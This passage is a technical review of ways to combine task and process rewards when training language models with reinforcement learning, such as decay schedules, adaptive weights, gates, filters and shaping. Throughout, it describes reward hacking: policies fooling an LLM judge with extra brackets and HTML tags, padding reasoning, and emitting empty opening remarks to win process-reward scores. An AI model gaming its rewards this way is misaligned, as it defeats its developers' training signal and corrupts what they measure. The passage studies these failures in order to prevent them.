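The start of the decay should depend on the policy's performance, because a step number that suits one model may not suit another. In Wang's runs with a constant λ, the 4B model's success rate peaked at step 25 and began a steady decline at about step 45. The 8B model's peaked at step 20 and began to decline at about step 48. The 1.7B model showed no clear early gain and was already declining by step 15 to 20. Decaying λ from step 20 to step 30 would have finished before the decline in the two larger models and started too late for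 the smallest.

A developer can use a pilot run with a fixed weight to time the decay. They find the point at which held-out task performance stops improving, or at which attempts grow longer without doing better, and set the decay to finish before then. Another method requires less training: the developer saves checkpoints during the fixed-weight run, returns to one from before the decline and starts the decay there. In the video-editing study, this meant repeating 30 updates instead of 50. The monitoring signals from the previous section can help the developer choose a checkpoint, but the final comparison needs tasks that were not used to choose it.

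The pilot may also show that no decay is necessary. On Deng and colleagues' robot tasks, the process score agreed closely with success, so there was little over-optimisation for decay to prevent, and reducing λ brought no consistent benefit.

The length of the decay matters most when λ controls the strength of the process reward, as it does with separate normalisation or when GRPO subtracts only the mean. A gradual decline then avoids a sudden change in the objective, and with PPO it gives the value network time to adjust. Neither study compared a gradual decline with an abrupt one, so there is no evidence for a particular number of updates. If the code adds the rewards before normalising, a longer decay mainly extends the time that the process reward acts at full strength on all-fail groups. In that case, the developer should change the normalisation first or, failing that, switch the process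 reward off early and completely.

The right final value of λ depends on the purpose of the process reward. If the process reward serves only to help the policy learn the task, λ should reach exactly zero, with enough training left for the task reward to correct bad habits. The video-editing run spent 40% of its updates at zero. Once λ is zero, the judge no longer has to score every rollout, which saves computing time, though scoring a small sample would still help show whether the good habits last. If good conduct matters in its own right, nothing protects it once the weight is zero. A small positive final weight may then be better, but only if λ is outside the normalisation.

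### Early stopping and the missing comparisons

Early stopping is the simplest alternative to a decay. The developer trains with a fixed weight, tests the checkpoints and keeps the best one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes an experiment where this would have helped. A small language model judged answers to GSM8K problems, with the correct answer in its prompt, and its score was the only reward. The policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The score rose sharply, but test accuracy peaked early and then fell.

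Early stopping can only keep what the policy has already learned. Even at its peak, Tan and colleagues' rubric-only run was less accurate than the best checkpoint trained on the task reward alone. Decaying the process reward lets the policy keep learning the task after that reward is gone. In the GSM8K experiment, a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients also prevented excessive hacking without ending the run. The gradient grew when the hacking began, so its size could serve as a stopping signal, although according to the same paper it can be misleading with some reward models.

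The video-editing results do not show how much of the final score came from the decay and how much the policy had already gained by update 20. Several comparisons would help separate the possible causes.

| Comparison to add | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Validation scores for the fixed run at updates 20 and 30 | How much early stopping would have achieved |
| λ cut to zero at update 20 | Whether a gradual decline does better than an abrupt one |
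| A constant λ of 0.22 | Whether timing matters, or only the total amount of process weight |
| A fixed λ of 0.5 with a small cost per turn | Whether repairing the reward works as well as withdrawing it |
| Random process scores with the same decay | Whether the judge's assessments caused the gain |
| A decay window chosen on some films and tested on others | Whether the timing carries over |
| At least three training seeds per arm | Whether the ranking of the methods is repeatable |

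The constant weight of 0.22 is the average of the decaying weight over all 50 updates. If it matched the score of 0.447, the simplest explanation would be that 0.5 was too high, and a developer could use a lower fixed weight without a schedule. Testing the old checkpoints would be the comparison that takes the least compute, because Zhao and colleagues saved one every two updates and no further training would be needed.

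## Adjusting the weight from training signals

With a preset schedule, the designer has to guess when the process reward will stop helping, but an adaptive rule can adjust the weights in response to what happens during the run. Some rules raise the weight of whichever reward lags, some favour the reward that is changing the policy most, and others hold a reward at a target value. Most papers that propose such rules report better results than with fixed weights. But they usually test whether a rule can balance several reliable rewards, not whether it can stop a policy that has learned to game a reward.

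### Raising the weight of rewards that lag

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, set each process weight to one minus the success rate. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The process rewards record whether an attempt has the required format, compiles, and can be turned into a physical circuit (synthesis). The task rewards record whether the circuit passes its tests and how its power use, delay and area compare with a reference design. If p is the share of attempts in the batch that earn a given process reward, its weight becomes

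α_new = β · α_old + (1 − β) · (1 − p)

where β smooths the changes. Without smoothing, the weight for compiling would be 0.8 when 20% of attempts compile and 0.1 when 90% do. With a β of 0.9, a weight of 0.8 would fall only to 0.73 in the first update after a jump to 90%.

The falling weight matters because the method normalises each reward separately. If seven attempts in a group of eight compile, the one that fails gets a syntax advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35. If four of the eight pass their tests, the test advantages are about ±0.94. At a constant weight of 1, a single syntax error would therefore move the policy more than the test results do. A weight of 0.125 reduces the failed attempt's syntax advantage to −0.31.

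Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 84.1% of the benchmark problems within five attempts when trained with adaptive weights, compared with 72.5% when trained with constant process weights. The share of designs that passed synthesis was 70.9% with adaptive weights and 63.2% with constant ones. These are large gains, but Chen and colleagues do not give the value of the constant weights, so a lower constant might have done as well. The benchmark is also small. Most of its reported scores are multiples of 1/44, which suggests that it has 44 problems and that the model solved about five more of them with adaptive weights.

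Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, adapt the weight of the task reward as well. They trained Qwen3-14B to compare two answers by writing out a discussion among several imaginary judges. One reward scores the final verdict, with partial credit if the panel was right at an earlier stage. The others score the quality of the discussion, whether discussing was worthwhile, and the format. Their rule, AdaReward, compares each reward's batch average R̄ with a target ρ:

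w̃ = w · [1 + a(ρ − R̄)], where a is 0.5 below the target and 0.1 above it

w_new = 0.3w + 0.7w̃

The update happens every five steps. The verdict's weight starts at 5 and must stay between 3 and 10, while the weight for discussion quality starts at 2 and must stay between 1 and 4. If the verdict reward averages 0.75 against its target of 0.95, its weight rises from 5 to 5.35 in one update. If discussion quality averages 0.95 against a target of 0.85, its weight falls only from 2 to 1.986.

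With these settings, the rule raises weights much faster than it lowers them. A discussion score stuck at 0.50 would double its weight in six updates, or 30 steps. A perfect score of 1 would take about 66 updates, or 330 steps, to halve it. The format reward has a target of 0.99, so it can exceed the target by at most 0.01 and would need about 5,000 steps. Mastered rewards therefore lose influence mainly because the weights of the others grow. (The method normalises the combined advantage afterwards, so only the ratios between the weights matter.)

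Qian and colleagues tested adaptive weights on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how well models judge answers. When they normalised the rewards separately, as in GDPO, the adaptive weights raised accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. With ordinary GRPO, the gains were 2.5 and 1.7 points. Each test set has about 3,000 to 4,000 items, so the choice of items adds less uncertainty than not knowing how much a second training run would differ. The comparison also includes only one set of fixed weights for each method.

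*DRBO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to the "bottleneck effect", where one weak measure holds back the whole system. The method measures performance on each metric and shifts weight towards the weaker ones. The paper reports better overall and more balanced results for text with citations and for online shopping conversations. In both settings, the aim was to improve several qualities of the output together, not to protect a task reward from an unreliable judge.

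### Verified reasoning claims in chess

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to the problem of combining a task reward with a process-quality reward. It trains language models to find the best move in a chess position and explain the choice truthfully. The models first learn a fixed format from 10,000 synthetic explanations. Each explanation analyses several candidate moves and makes specific claims about them, which a program can extract and compare with analysis from Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

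There are seven process rewards. Three check whether the model correctly identifies captures, checks and forced checkmates. Three compare its estimate of the advantage in pawns, its estimated win rate and its predicted continuation with Stockfish's. The last checks whether the model chooses the move to which it gave the highest win rate. The total reward is

R = R_format + R_accuracy + λ · Σ w_k r_k

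where r_k is the reward for claim type k and the weights w_k add up to 1. R_accuracy comes from a small chess network that scores the chosen move from 0 to 1.

The weight w_k for each skill depends on its headroom, h_k = 1 − μ_k, where μ_k is a moving average of the skill's reward. Each weight is proportional to exp(h_k/T), with a minimum of 0.05, and a lower temperature T favours weak skills more strongly. For example, if the skills are three types of claim with average rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and T is 1, the weights would be 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47.

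These weights only divide the process reward among its parts. The balance between reasoning and accuracy depends on λ, which stayed at 1 throughout training. Since both rewards run from 0 to 1, this is the limit at which a wrong answer with the best reasoning score ties with a correct answer with the worst. The paper reports no other value of λ, so it provides no evidence about adapting the balance during training.

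| Model | Training | Best-move accuracy | Win-rate error | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Synthetic explanations only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3-8B | Then accuracy reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3-8B | Then accuracy and process rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Synthetic explanations only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 0.978 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then accuracy reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 0.312 |
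| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Then accuracy and process rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 0.985 |

Training on accuracy alone produced equally good moves with much worse explanations. Almost 70% of the Llama model's chosen moves contradicted its own win-rate estimates. Win-rate error rose partly because some estimates were missing, and the evaluation counts a missing estimate as the largest possible error. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on accuracy reached that maximum, so it had apparently stopped giving usable estimates.

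The process rewards also made the model's final move depend more on its explanation. When the researchers reordered the win rates in the explanation, the model trained with process rewards changed its move in 93.6% of positions, compared with 41.5% for the model trained on accuracy alone. This is stronger evidence than a judge's rating of the text, because it tests whether the move depends on what the model wrote.

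Most of this improvement probably comes from checking the claims, and less of it from the adaptive weights. With 10,000 synthetic explanations, adaptive weights did only modestly better than fixed ones. They helped more when the model had first learned from a million positions: win-rate error was 18.66 percentage points, compared with 21.97 for fixed weights, and the overlap between the predicted continuation and Stockfish's was 0.40, compared with 0.38. The researchers suggest that extra weight on a difficult skill helps little until the model knows enough to improve at it.

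The changes in the weights during training support this view. The model soon learned to recognise checks, and the weight for that skill fell from 0.143 to the minimum within 20 steps. The predicted continuation received the largest weight throughout, reaching 0.24 by step 300, yet its training reward stayed below 0.05. Headroom measures how far a score is from its maximum, not whether the policy can raise it. (Anyone reusing the formula should also check the temperature. With seven claim types and the published T of 1, no weight can fall below about 0.058, so the reported drop to 0.05 implies a lower temperature.)

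The same approach worked on GSM8K with the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Process rewards barely changed accuracy (76.3% with them, 76.0% without), but they raised the share of correct arithmetic steps from 65.8% to 90.5% and the share of final answers that matched the reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%. When only the arithmetic was rewarded, the arithmetic score was the same but 81.7% of answers matched the reasoning, so the second process reward improved consistency without improving arithmetic. The paper does not compare adaptive with fixed weights on this task.

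One further chess run rewarded ratings from GPT-4o-mini instead of verified claims. Two other judges rated the resulting explanations 2.25 and 2.65 out of 5, compared with 3.42 and 3.50 for explanations from the run that rewarded verified claims. A model trained on accuracy alone, without the synthetic explanations, scored 2.71 with both judges. Rewarding GPT-4o-mini's ratings therefore seems to have brought no improvement in the other judges' ratings. The model had learned to think out loud and question itself, which GPT-4o-mini may have wrongly scored as careful analysis. Changing the weights would not have corrected that error. Using GPT-4o-mini as a judge also added about 25% to training time, while checking claims against stored engine results added about 3%.

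### Favouring the reward that moves learning most

A low score may mean that a skill is out of reach, so some rules measure each reward's effect on training instead. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, use gradients. The gradient g_k of a reward is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that reward fastest, and its length shows how fast. Their rule calculates an influence score for each reward and updates its weight:

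I_k = g_k · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_K)

w_k,new ∝ w_k · exp(ηI_k/μ)

where η/μ sets the speed of change. The dot product is high when a reward's gradient is long and points in the same direction as the others. The rule therefore favours rewards whose improvement should also help the rest.

With only a task reward and a process reward, however, the alignment between them cancels. Both influence scores contain the same term, g_T · g_P, so their difference is

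I_P − I_T = |g_P|² − |g_T|²

The rule then gives more weight to the longer gradient, even if the two conflict. Suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the process gradient is (−1, 2), so improving the process score lowers the task reward. The influence scores are 0 for the task reward and 4 for the process reward. With equal starting weights and an η/μ of 0.1, one update raises the process reward's share of the weight from 0.50 to about 0.60.

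Lu and colleagues mainly tested three rewards on mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B: accuracy, brevity and clarity, each scored 0 or 1 by simple rules. They averaged the results over the checkpoints on the *Pareto front*, those that no other checkpoint beat on one measure without doing worse on another. Under GRPO, three fixed weightings reached accuracies of 83.0% to 83.6% with answers of 831 to 861 tokens. The gradient rule reached 83.6% with 650 tokens and also had the highest clarity score. During training, the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy.

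Another experiment in the same paper weakens this comparison. With a constant learning rate and other changes to the training settings, a fixed weighting that favoured brevity and clarity reached 83.7% with 650 tokens, practically the same result. The training settings may therefore matter as much as the adaptive weights. Under REINFORCE, a simpler training method, the gradient rule was 3.8 points more accurate than the best fixed weighting. Under RLOO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group, the gradient rule produced shorter answers than the best fixed weighting but was one point less accurate. Lu and colleagues also found only limited gains on two other models, for which shorter answers were less accurate and the rule could not remove this conflict between the rewards.

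The method needs a separate gradient for every reward. Lu and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the middle layers of the model. To keep the mathematics valid, they also left the KL penalty out of the rewards and set the clipping limits too high to have any practical effect. The KL penalty and clipping both limit how far the policy drifts, so removing them is riskier with an unreliable process reward than with three simple rules.

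Their second method keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front on validation problems. This should have no effect under standard GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor that a whole group shares. The reported GRPO results nevertheless differ from the fixed-weight results by up to 1.8 points of accuracy and about 80 tokens. If the code used the standard division, those gaps roughly show how much results vary between runs.

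The spread of the rewards is a cheaper signal than the gradient, and *DVAO* (2026) uses variance to set the weights. Such rules give little weight to a reward that hardly differs between rollouts, since GRPO can learn little from it. In the simplest version, each weight is proportional to the reward's standard deviation σ_k. If the method also normalises the rewards separately, the two steps cancel:

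σ_k · (r_k − mean_k)/σ_k = r_k − mean_k

The result is the plain sum with only the mean subtracted. In the earlier group with one success and three failures, the standard deviation was 0.5 for the task reward and 0.258 for the process reward, so they would get 66% and 34% of the weight. When all four attempts fail, the task reward has no spread and the process reward gets 100%. Measuring the spread over the whole batch would reduce this effect, but batches with many groups where every attempt fails would still shift weight towards the process reward.

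### Holding a reward at a target

Constrained methods treat one reward as a requirement. The policy maximises the task reward on condition that the average process score P̄ reaches a target c. The process weight λ then becomes a multiplier (a Lagrange multiplier, in mathematical terms), which the training code updates by

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(c − P̄))

With a target of 0.7, an η of 0.5 and a λ of 0.3, an average process score of 0.5 raises λ to 0.4. An average of 0.9 instead lowers λ to 0.2, and two more updates at that score bring it to zero. Improving the process score further then adds nothing to the policy's reward. AdaReward sets minimum weights, so every reward stays active.

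The best-known comparison with fixed weights is in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which trained a chat model to be helpful while keeping a separate harmfulness score below a limit. The paper compared an adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights still gave a worse balance than the multiplier. The wide range of weights makes this a fairer test than using a single fixed weight. But both scores came from learned models of human preferences, and neither measured the quality of the reasoning.

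In *Enhancing Safety in RLHF via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) later criticised constraints on average safety, because a model can meet them by being excessively cautious on some prompts and unsafe on others. They apply the constraint to each prompt instead. A target for the average process score has the same weakness, since a policy could meet it by reasoning very well on easy problems and badly on hard ones. Multipliers can also oscillate, because λ keeps rising for as long as the score is below the target and may be far too high by the time the policy responds.

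Moskovitz, Singh, Strouse and colleagues (2023) used constraints to limit over-optimisation in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained a dialogue model on a combination of imperfect rewards and looked for each reward's *proxy point*, the score beyond which increasing the reward no longer improves real performance. A multiplier then holds each reward near its proxy point, so the policy can keep training without over-optimising the reward, whereas early stopping would end training.

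The proxy point is hard to find because the proxy score keeps rising after real performance peaks, as it did in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A developer has to apply a trusted measure from outside the reward at enough checkpoints to locate that peak. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that the proxy points depended on one another when the rewards were correlated, so a threshold found for the process reward alone may be wrong once the task reward is added.

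### How the rules respond when a policy games the process reward

Suppose a policy learns to pad its reasoning. Over 100 steps, its average process score rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its success rate falls from 50% to 40%. The table shows each formula applied to this case.

| Rule | What happens to the process weight | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the process score | It falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | A harsh or noisy judge keeps a high weight |
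| AdaReward with a target of 0.85 | It rises until the score reaches 0.85, then falls slowly | The minimum weight keeps some pressure on |
| Headroom among process rewards | It moves to other process rewards, and the total stays the same | Process rewards as a whole never lose weight |
| Gradient influence, two rewards | It rises for as long as the process gradient is the longer one | A conflict with the task has no effect |
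| Spread of the rewards | It can rise while only some attempts use the trick, then falls as they all do | The weight may be highest while the trick is spreading |
| Multiplier with a target of 0.7 | It rises until the score reaches 0.7, then falls, possibly to zero | A target that honest work cannot reach drives it up |

The rule in *ChipSeek* protects against exploits better than the other lag-based rules, although Chen and colleagues designed it for a different purpose. It works only when the exploit produces high scores. If the policy games a judge whose scores rarely exceed 0.4, the weight never drops below 0.6. The rule also needs λ to be applied outside the normalisation, because otherwise a falling weight cancels out in all-fail groups.

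Gradient-based weighting is the most worrying method in this case. In the earlier GSM8K experiment with a small judge, the gradient grew when the policy began to exploit the judge. A rule that gives more weight to rewards with larger gradients could therefore increase the judge's influence when this happens. Lu and colleagues used three rule-based rewards, which were harder to exploit in this way, so their results do not show whether the weighting would have this effect.

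Under several of the rules, the weight falls when the process score is high. If the policy then drops the padding, the score falls and the weight rises again. The policy may then relearn to pad, or it may settle at the target score by padding. A multiplier limits the incentive to raise the process score, but it doesn't control whether the policy earns that score through sound reasoning or padding.

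AdaReward has a partial safeguard because it also adapts the task weight. When the success rate falls from 50% to 40%, the task reward moves further from its target, so its weight rises faster. In the padding example, which starts with a task weight of 5 and a process weight of 2, one update at the final scores would lower the ratio of process weight to task weight from 0.40 to about 0.33. But if the policy already succeeds 90% of the time, a low process score can raise the process weight faster than the task weight.

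A rule meant to prevent gaming could lower λ when the process score rises while accuracy on held-out tasks falls, and leave λ unchanged when both improve. Capping λ below the outscoring limit would stop the rule from setting an excessive weight to compensate for a harsh judge. Measuring accuracy reliably takes many problems, so this rule would react more slowly than one based on training rewards. The final evaluation needs tasks that the rule has not used.

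Testing such a rule would require a process reward with a known exploit. Rahman and colleagues' average over steps would be suitable because it reliably led to padding in their run. An informative experiment would add an independent task reward and compare the adaptive rule with both the best fixed weight from a sweep and a fixed weight equal to the rule's average λ.

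## Letting the task result limit the process reward

With an adaptive weight, a failed attempt can still receive the process reward. Other methods restrict how that reward is used. A gate gives it only when the attempt succeeds, and a filter uses it only to choose which rollouts to train on. Still other methods change how credit is divided among the steps of an attempt. Gates and filters have mostly beaten a plain sum of the two rewards, although some of the sums used weights that made them weak baselines. A strict gate also doesn't help the policy on tasks it almost never solves.

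### Paying for reasoning only when the code passes

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to reason about a programming problem and then write the program. (An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.) Their reward is

R = R_format + R_task + pass · R_process

where "pass" is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. R_process runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a reward model that scores the reasoning. To train that model, they had a larger language model write some reasoning for each problem, then an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, such as a factual error or a missing step. The reward model learned to prefer the better version in each pair.

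Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% on a set of coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO without the process reward and 58.5% after GRPO with the gated reward. On LiveCodeBench, one of those benchmarks, the gated model also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens than the model trained without a process reward, so it did not gain by padding. The same reward model improved a mathematics model's average from 48.0% to 51.5%, though part of that gain comes from solving two more of the 30 AIME problems.

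Fan and colleagues compared the strict gate with two looser rules over the first 500 training steps. Under the first, which simply added the process reward, the process score approached 1.0 within 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. The second, a soft gate, multiplied the process reward by the share of tests passed. It did better than the plain sum but worse than the strict gate.

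GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why the soft gate was too weak. If every program in a group passes 10% of the tests, the soft gate cuts the process rewards to a tenth, but the division cancels that factor just as it cancels a small λ. A strict gate sets all the process rewards in that group to zero, so they cannot affect the advantages.

The reward model was only 62.6% accurate on 219 hand-checked pairs of good and flawed reasoning, where guessing would give 50%. It still helped behind a gate and did harm when simply added to the task reward, which is good evidence that the gate caused the difference.

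### Multiplying the scores

A gated sum never takes away the reward for a correct answer. A product can. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained models that answer questions about images with

R = 0.9 · (R_judge × R_think × R_answer) + 0.1 · R_format

R_judge is 1 if the model decides correctly whether the question needs written reasoning. R_think is the average of three yes-or-no checks by an LLM judge, which cover the logic, the facts and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. A correct answer that fails one check gets two thirds of the main reward, and one that fails all three gets no more than a wrong answer.

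In the earlier group of eight, the correct answer that the judge scored 0.5 had an advantage of −0.41 when the two rewards were multiplied and −1.50 under PAPO. A gated sum with a process weight of 1 gives it +0.07, so training still reinforces it slightly. Multiplication and PAPO therefore need a judge that rarely marks down sound reasoning.

Shu and colleagues compared the product of the three scores with their plain average. The product reached 49.4% on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, and the average reached 46.1%. The product also led by 3.1 and 2.3 points on two other benchmarks. But the average was a poor baseline, because it gave 2/3 to a wrong answer with full marks for judgement and reasoning and only 1/3 to a correct answer with no marks for either. On MathVision it did worse than training on the answer reward alone, which reached 47.3%. The comparison therefore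 does not show whether the product would beat a sum with a weight below the outscoring limit. In Tan and colleagues' mathematics runs, a product prevented collapse but hardly improved on the task reward alone.

The choice of judge mattered less than whether it gave yes-or-no verdicts or graded scores. MathVision scores ranged only from 48.4% to 49.7% with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judges. Replacing the verdicts with graded scores lowered accuracy on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, from 63.8% to 59.4%. Shu and colleagues think that judges cannot consistently tell a 0.7 from a 0.8, and that this adds noise to the advantages.

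### Keeping failures below the group mean

A gate treats all failed attempts alike, whether they went wrong at the first step or the last. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues kept the differences between failures without ever reinforcing a failed attempt. In their creative-writing task, one model scores the quality of a text and another checks constraints such as a word limit. Neither score measures process, but the same arithmetic works if a process score replaces the quality score and task success replaces the constraint check.

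The method subtracts a penalty δ from every text that breaks a constraint. For n texts, of which k break one, the smallest sufficient penalty is

δ = (n · r_max + n · g − Σr) / (n − k)

where r_max is the best score among the offending texts, Σr is the sum of all the scores and g is how far below the mean the best offender must end up. Take scores of 8, 8 and 3, where only the second text breaks a constraint, and a g of 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so the offending text has a negative advantage. The acceptable but badly written text has a lower one still, because the rule keeps offenders below the mean but not below every acceptable text.

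In the earlier four-rollout example, the correct attempt has a process score of 0.2 and the failures have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a g of 0.1, the penalty is 1.6, and the advantages are +1.45 for the correct attempt and −0.80, −0.48 and −0.16 for the failures. The penalty discourages all three failures, but the best-reasoned one least, whereas a gate would give each failure −0.50. If every attempt fails, n − k is zero and no penalty works, because the attempts cannot all lie below their own mean. Liao and colleagues discard those groups.

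Liao and colleagues compared the method with an equal average of the two scores. For Qwen2.5-32B, the method raised writing quality on WritingBench from 7.13 to 7.93, and accuracy on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 84.0% to 86.7%. Much of the writing gain depended on discarding uninformative groups, because the score reached only 7.34 when the penalty was used without that step. The IFEval gain did not depend on it, as accuracy was 87.1% without it. One of the four models tested, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did slightly worse with the method on a benchmark of complex instructions, scoring 52.4% against 53.9%. The study tried only one fixed weighting, so a better-chosen weight might have closed some of the gap.

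### Using process scores to select rollouts

A process score can also influence training without entering the reward at all. PROF, the method of Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, works in four stages for each problem:

- The policy writes n solutions, and a program checks their answers.
- A PRM scores each step, and the solution's score is the average, minus a penalty if it has only one step or too many.
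- The method ranks correct and wrong solutions separately. It keeps the best-scored correct ones and either the worst-scored or a random choice of the wrong ones, for a total of m.
- GRPO trains on the m solutions with the task reward alone.

The method keeps the numbers of correct and wrong solutions as equal as it can. If it keeps 8 of 16 solutions to a problem and 12 of the 16 are correct, it discards 8 of the correct ones. If only three are correct, it keeps all three, however bad their reasoning. The filter therefore removes few lucky guesses on hard problems.

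| Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks | Task reward only | PRM score added to the reward | Filter on correct solutions | Filter on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the PRM score to the reward did worse than leaving it out for all three models. The policy padded its solutions with repetitive steps, and their length grew uncontrollably. Ye and colleagues had used a weight of 0.8 because it worked best in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, so a weight that works well with one PRM can work badly with another. The filter was less sensitive to the choice of PRM. With a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the 7B model scored 51.0% with filtering of the correct solutions and 47.5% with the PRM scores added to the reward.

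The filter is robust because a high PRM score can only keep a solution in the batch, where its advantage depends on its answer. The policy can still gain a little by raising its PRM scores, since higher-scoring solutions are kept more often, but a score far above the cutoff brings no extra reward.

The filter is also imprecise. Among 2,000 solutions from the untrained 7B model, Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of the correct ones. Discarding the lower-scored half of the correct solutions removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice. By the same figures, it also removed about 44% of the sound ones. The PRM's ranking still contributed to the gain, since filtering at random did only slightly better than ordinary GRPO. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the correct answers from the model trained with filtering and 8% of those from the model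 trained with ordinary GRPO.

Filtering requires more sampling than GRPO for the same batch. Ye and colleagues therefore also let GRPO train on all 16 rollouts and compared the two methods at equal compute. The filter still performed better, most clearly on the hardest problems.

### Crediting a solution by its weakest step

Training methods that credit individual steps usually give each step the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. Their method, PURE, credits each step with the lowest score from that step onward, and gives no credit to steps after the lowest-scoring step.

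Suppose a PRM scores three steps 0.9, −0.6 and 0.4. Under the usual sum, their credits are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.4, so the first step gets positive credit even though it led straight into an error. Under PURE, the credits are −0.6, −0.6 and 0. The only code change is to multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). At a low temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, and the usual sum then gives PURE's credits.

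When the process scores were summed as usual, training collapsed almost at once. The PRM gave high scores to opening remarks about how to approach a problem, so the policy learned to write those without solving anything. When the minimum score was used instead, training on process scores alone matched training on correct answers with about 30% as many training steps. The best model also used the answer reward for a tenth of the data and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

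Taking the minimum removes the incentive for padding, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. But every step is another chance of a low score, so the policy can gain by writing fewer. Cheng and colleagues saw policies that put everything into one step or wrote no steps, and they had to adjust the baseline to stop the one-step case. *PRPO* (2026) objects that the minimum also discards the PRM's information about the better steps. A wrong solution still scores well if the PRM overrates every step, so only the answer reward ties the process reward to the task.

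### Payments that cancel over an attempt

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, assigns every state a number Φ, its potential. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and a PRM's score for that text could serve as the potential. A step from state s to state s′ earns

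F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count less. Language-model training usually sets it to 1.

Suppose a correct attempt and a wrong attempt each have three steps. In both, the potential starts at 0 and returns to 0 when the attempt ends.

| Attempt | Potential at the start and after each step | Shaping rewards | Sum | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
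| Correct | 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0 | +0.4, +0.3, −0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0 | +0.6, +0.3, −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The PRM scores the wrong attempt higher at every point, but the final step subtracts all the process reward that the earlier steps added. Padding doesn't increase the total either, because any gain in potential is subtracted by the end.

The result holds only if the potential depends on the state alone, by a rule that stays fixed during training, and the shaping reward uses the same discount factor as the task reward. Every attempt must also end at the same potential, normally zero. If the final potential stayed at the PRM's last score, the sum would equal that score minus the starting potential, and the policy would gain by ending on text that the PRM scores highly. Finally, training must maximise the plain expected sum of rewards. Normalising within a group changes that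 objective, which is one reason why Wang's small, bounded reward could still ruin a run.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem only concerns the best policy and does not guarantee that a training run of limited length will find it. The theorem also means that shaping cannot provide a lasting incentive to reason well, because two attempts that reach the right answer receive the same total reward however they got there. Shaping suits a developer who wants the process reward to speed up learning of the task. If the developer also wants better reasoning among correct answers, a gate is more suitable.

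### Subtracting the mean of each attempt

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to PRM scores that do not come from a potential. Its simpler method subtracts an attempt's average score from each step's score, so scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become +0.3, 0 and −0.3. The corrected scores always add up to zero, so only the task reward determines how whole attempts rank.

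Their other method, ADOPS, adjusts the process reward only where it could change the ranking. Suppose the best process total on a correct attempt is 3, or 4 with the task reward included. ADOPS cuts a wrong attempt's process total of 5 to just under 4, and raises a correct attempt's process total of 1 to 3. It leaves low process totals on wrong attempts unchanged. In effect, ADOPS still ranks failures by their process but treats all successes alike, which is the reverse of a gate.

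Forbes and colleagues tested both on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 attempts at 5,750 questions. Each step has a label of 1 or −1. For each question, they found the highest total of task and process rewards among the attempts, and counted an error whenever a correct attempt scored below it or a wrong attempt matched it.

| Process reward | Correct attempts below the top | Wrong attempts at the top | All errors |
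|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 44.8% | 3.2% | 48.0% |
| Delta | 0.6% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| Mean subtracted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Delta is the earlier remedy by Gao, Xu and colleagues, which leaves only the first step's score in the total.

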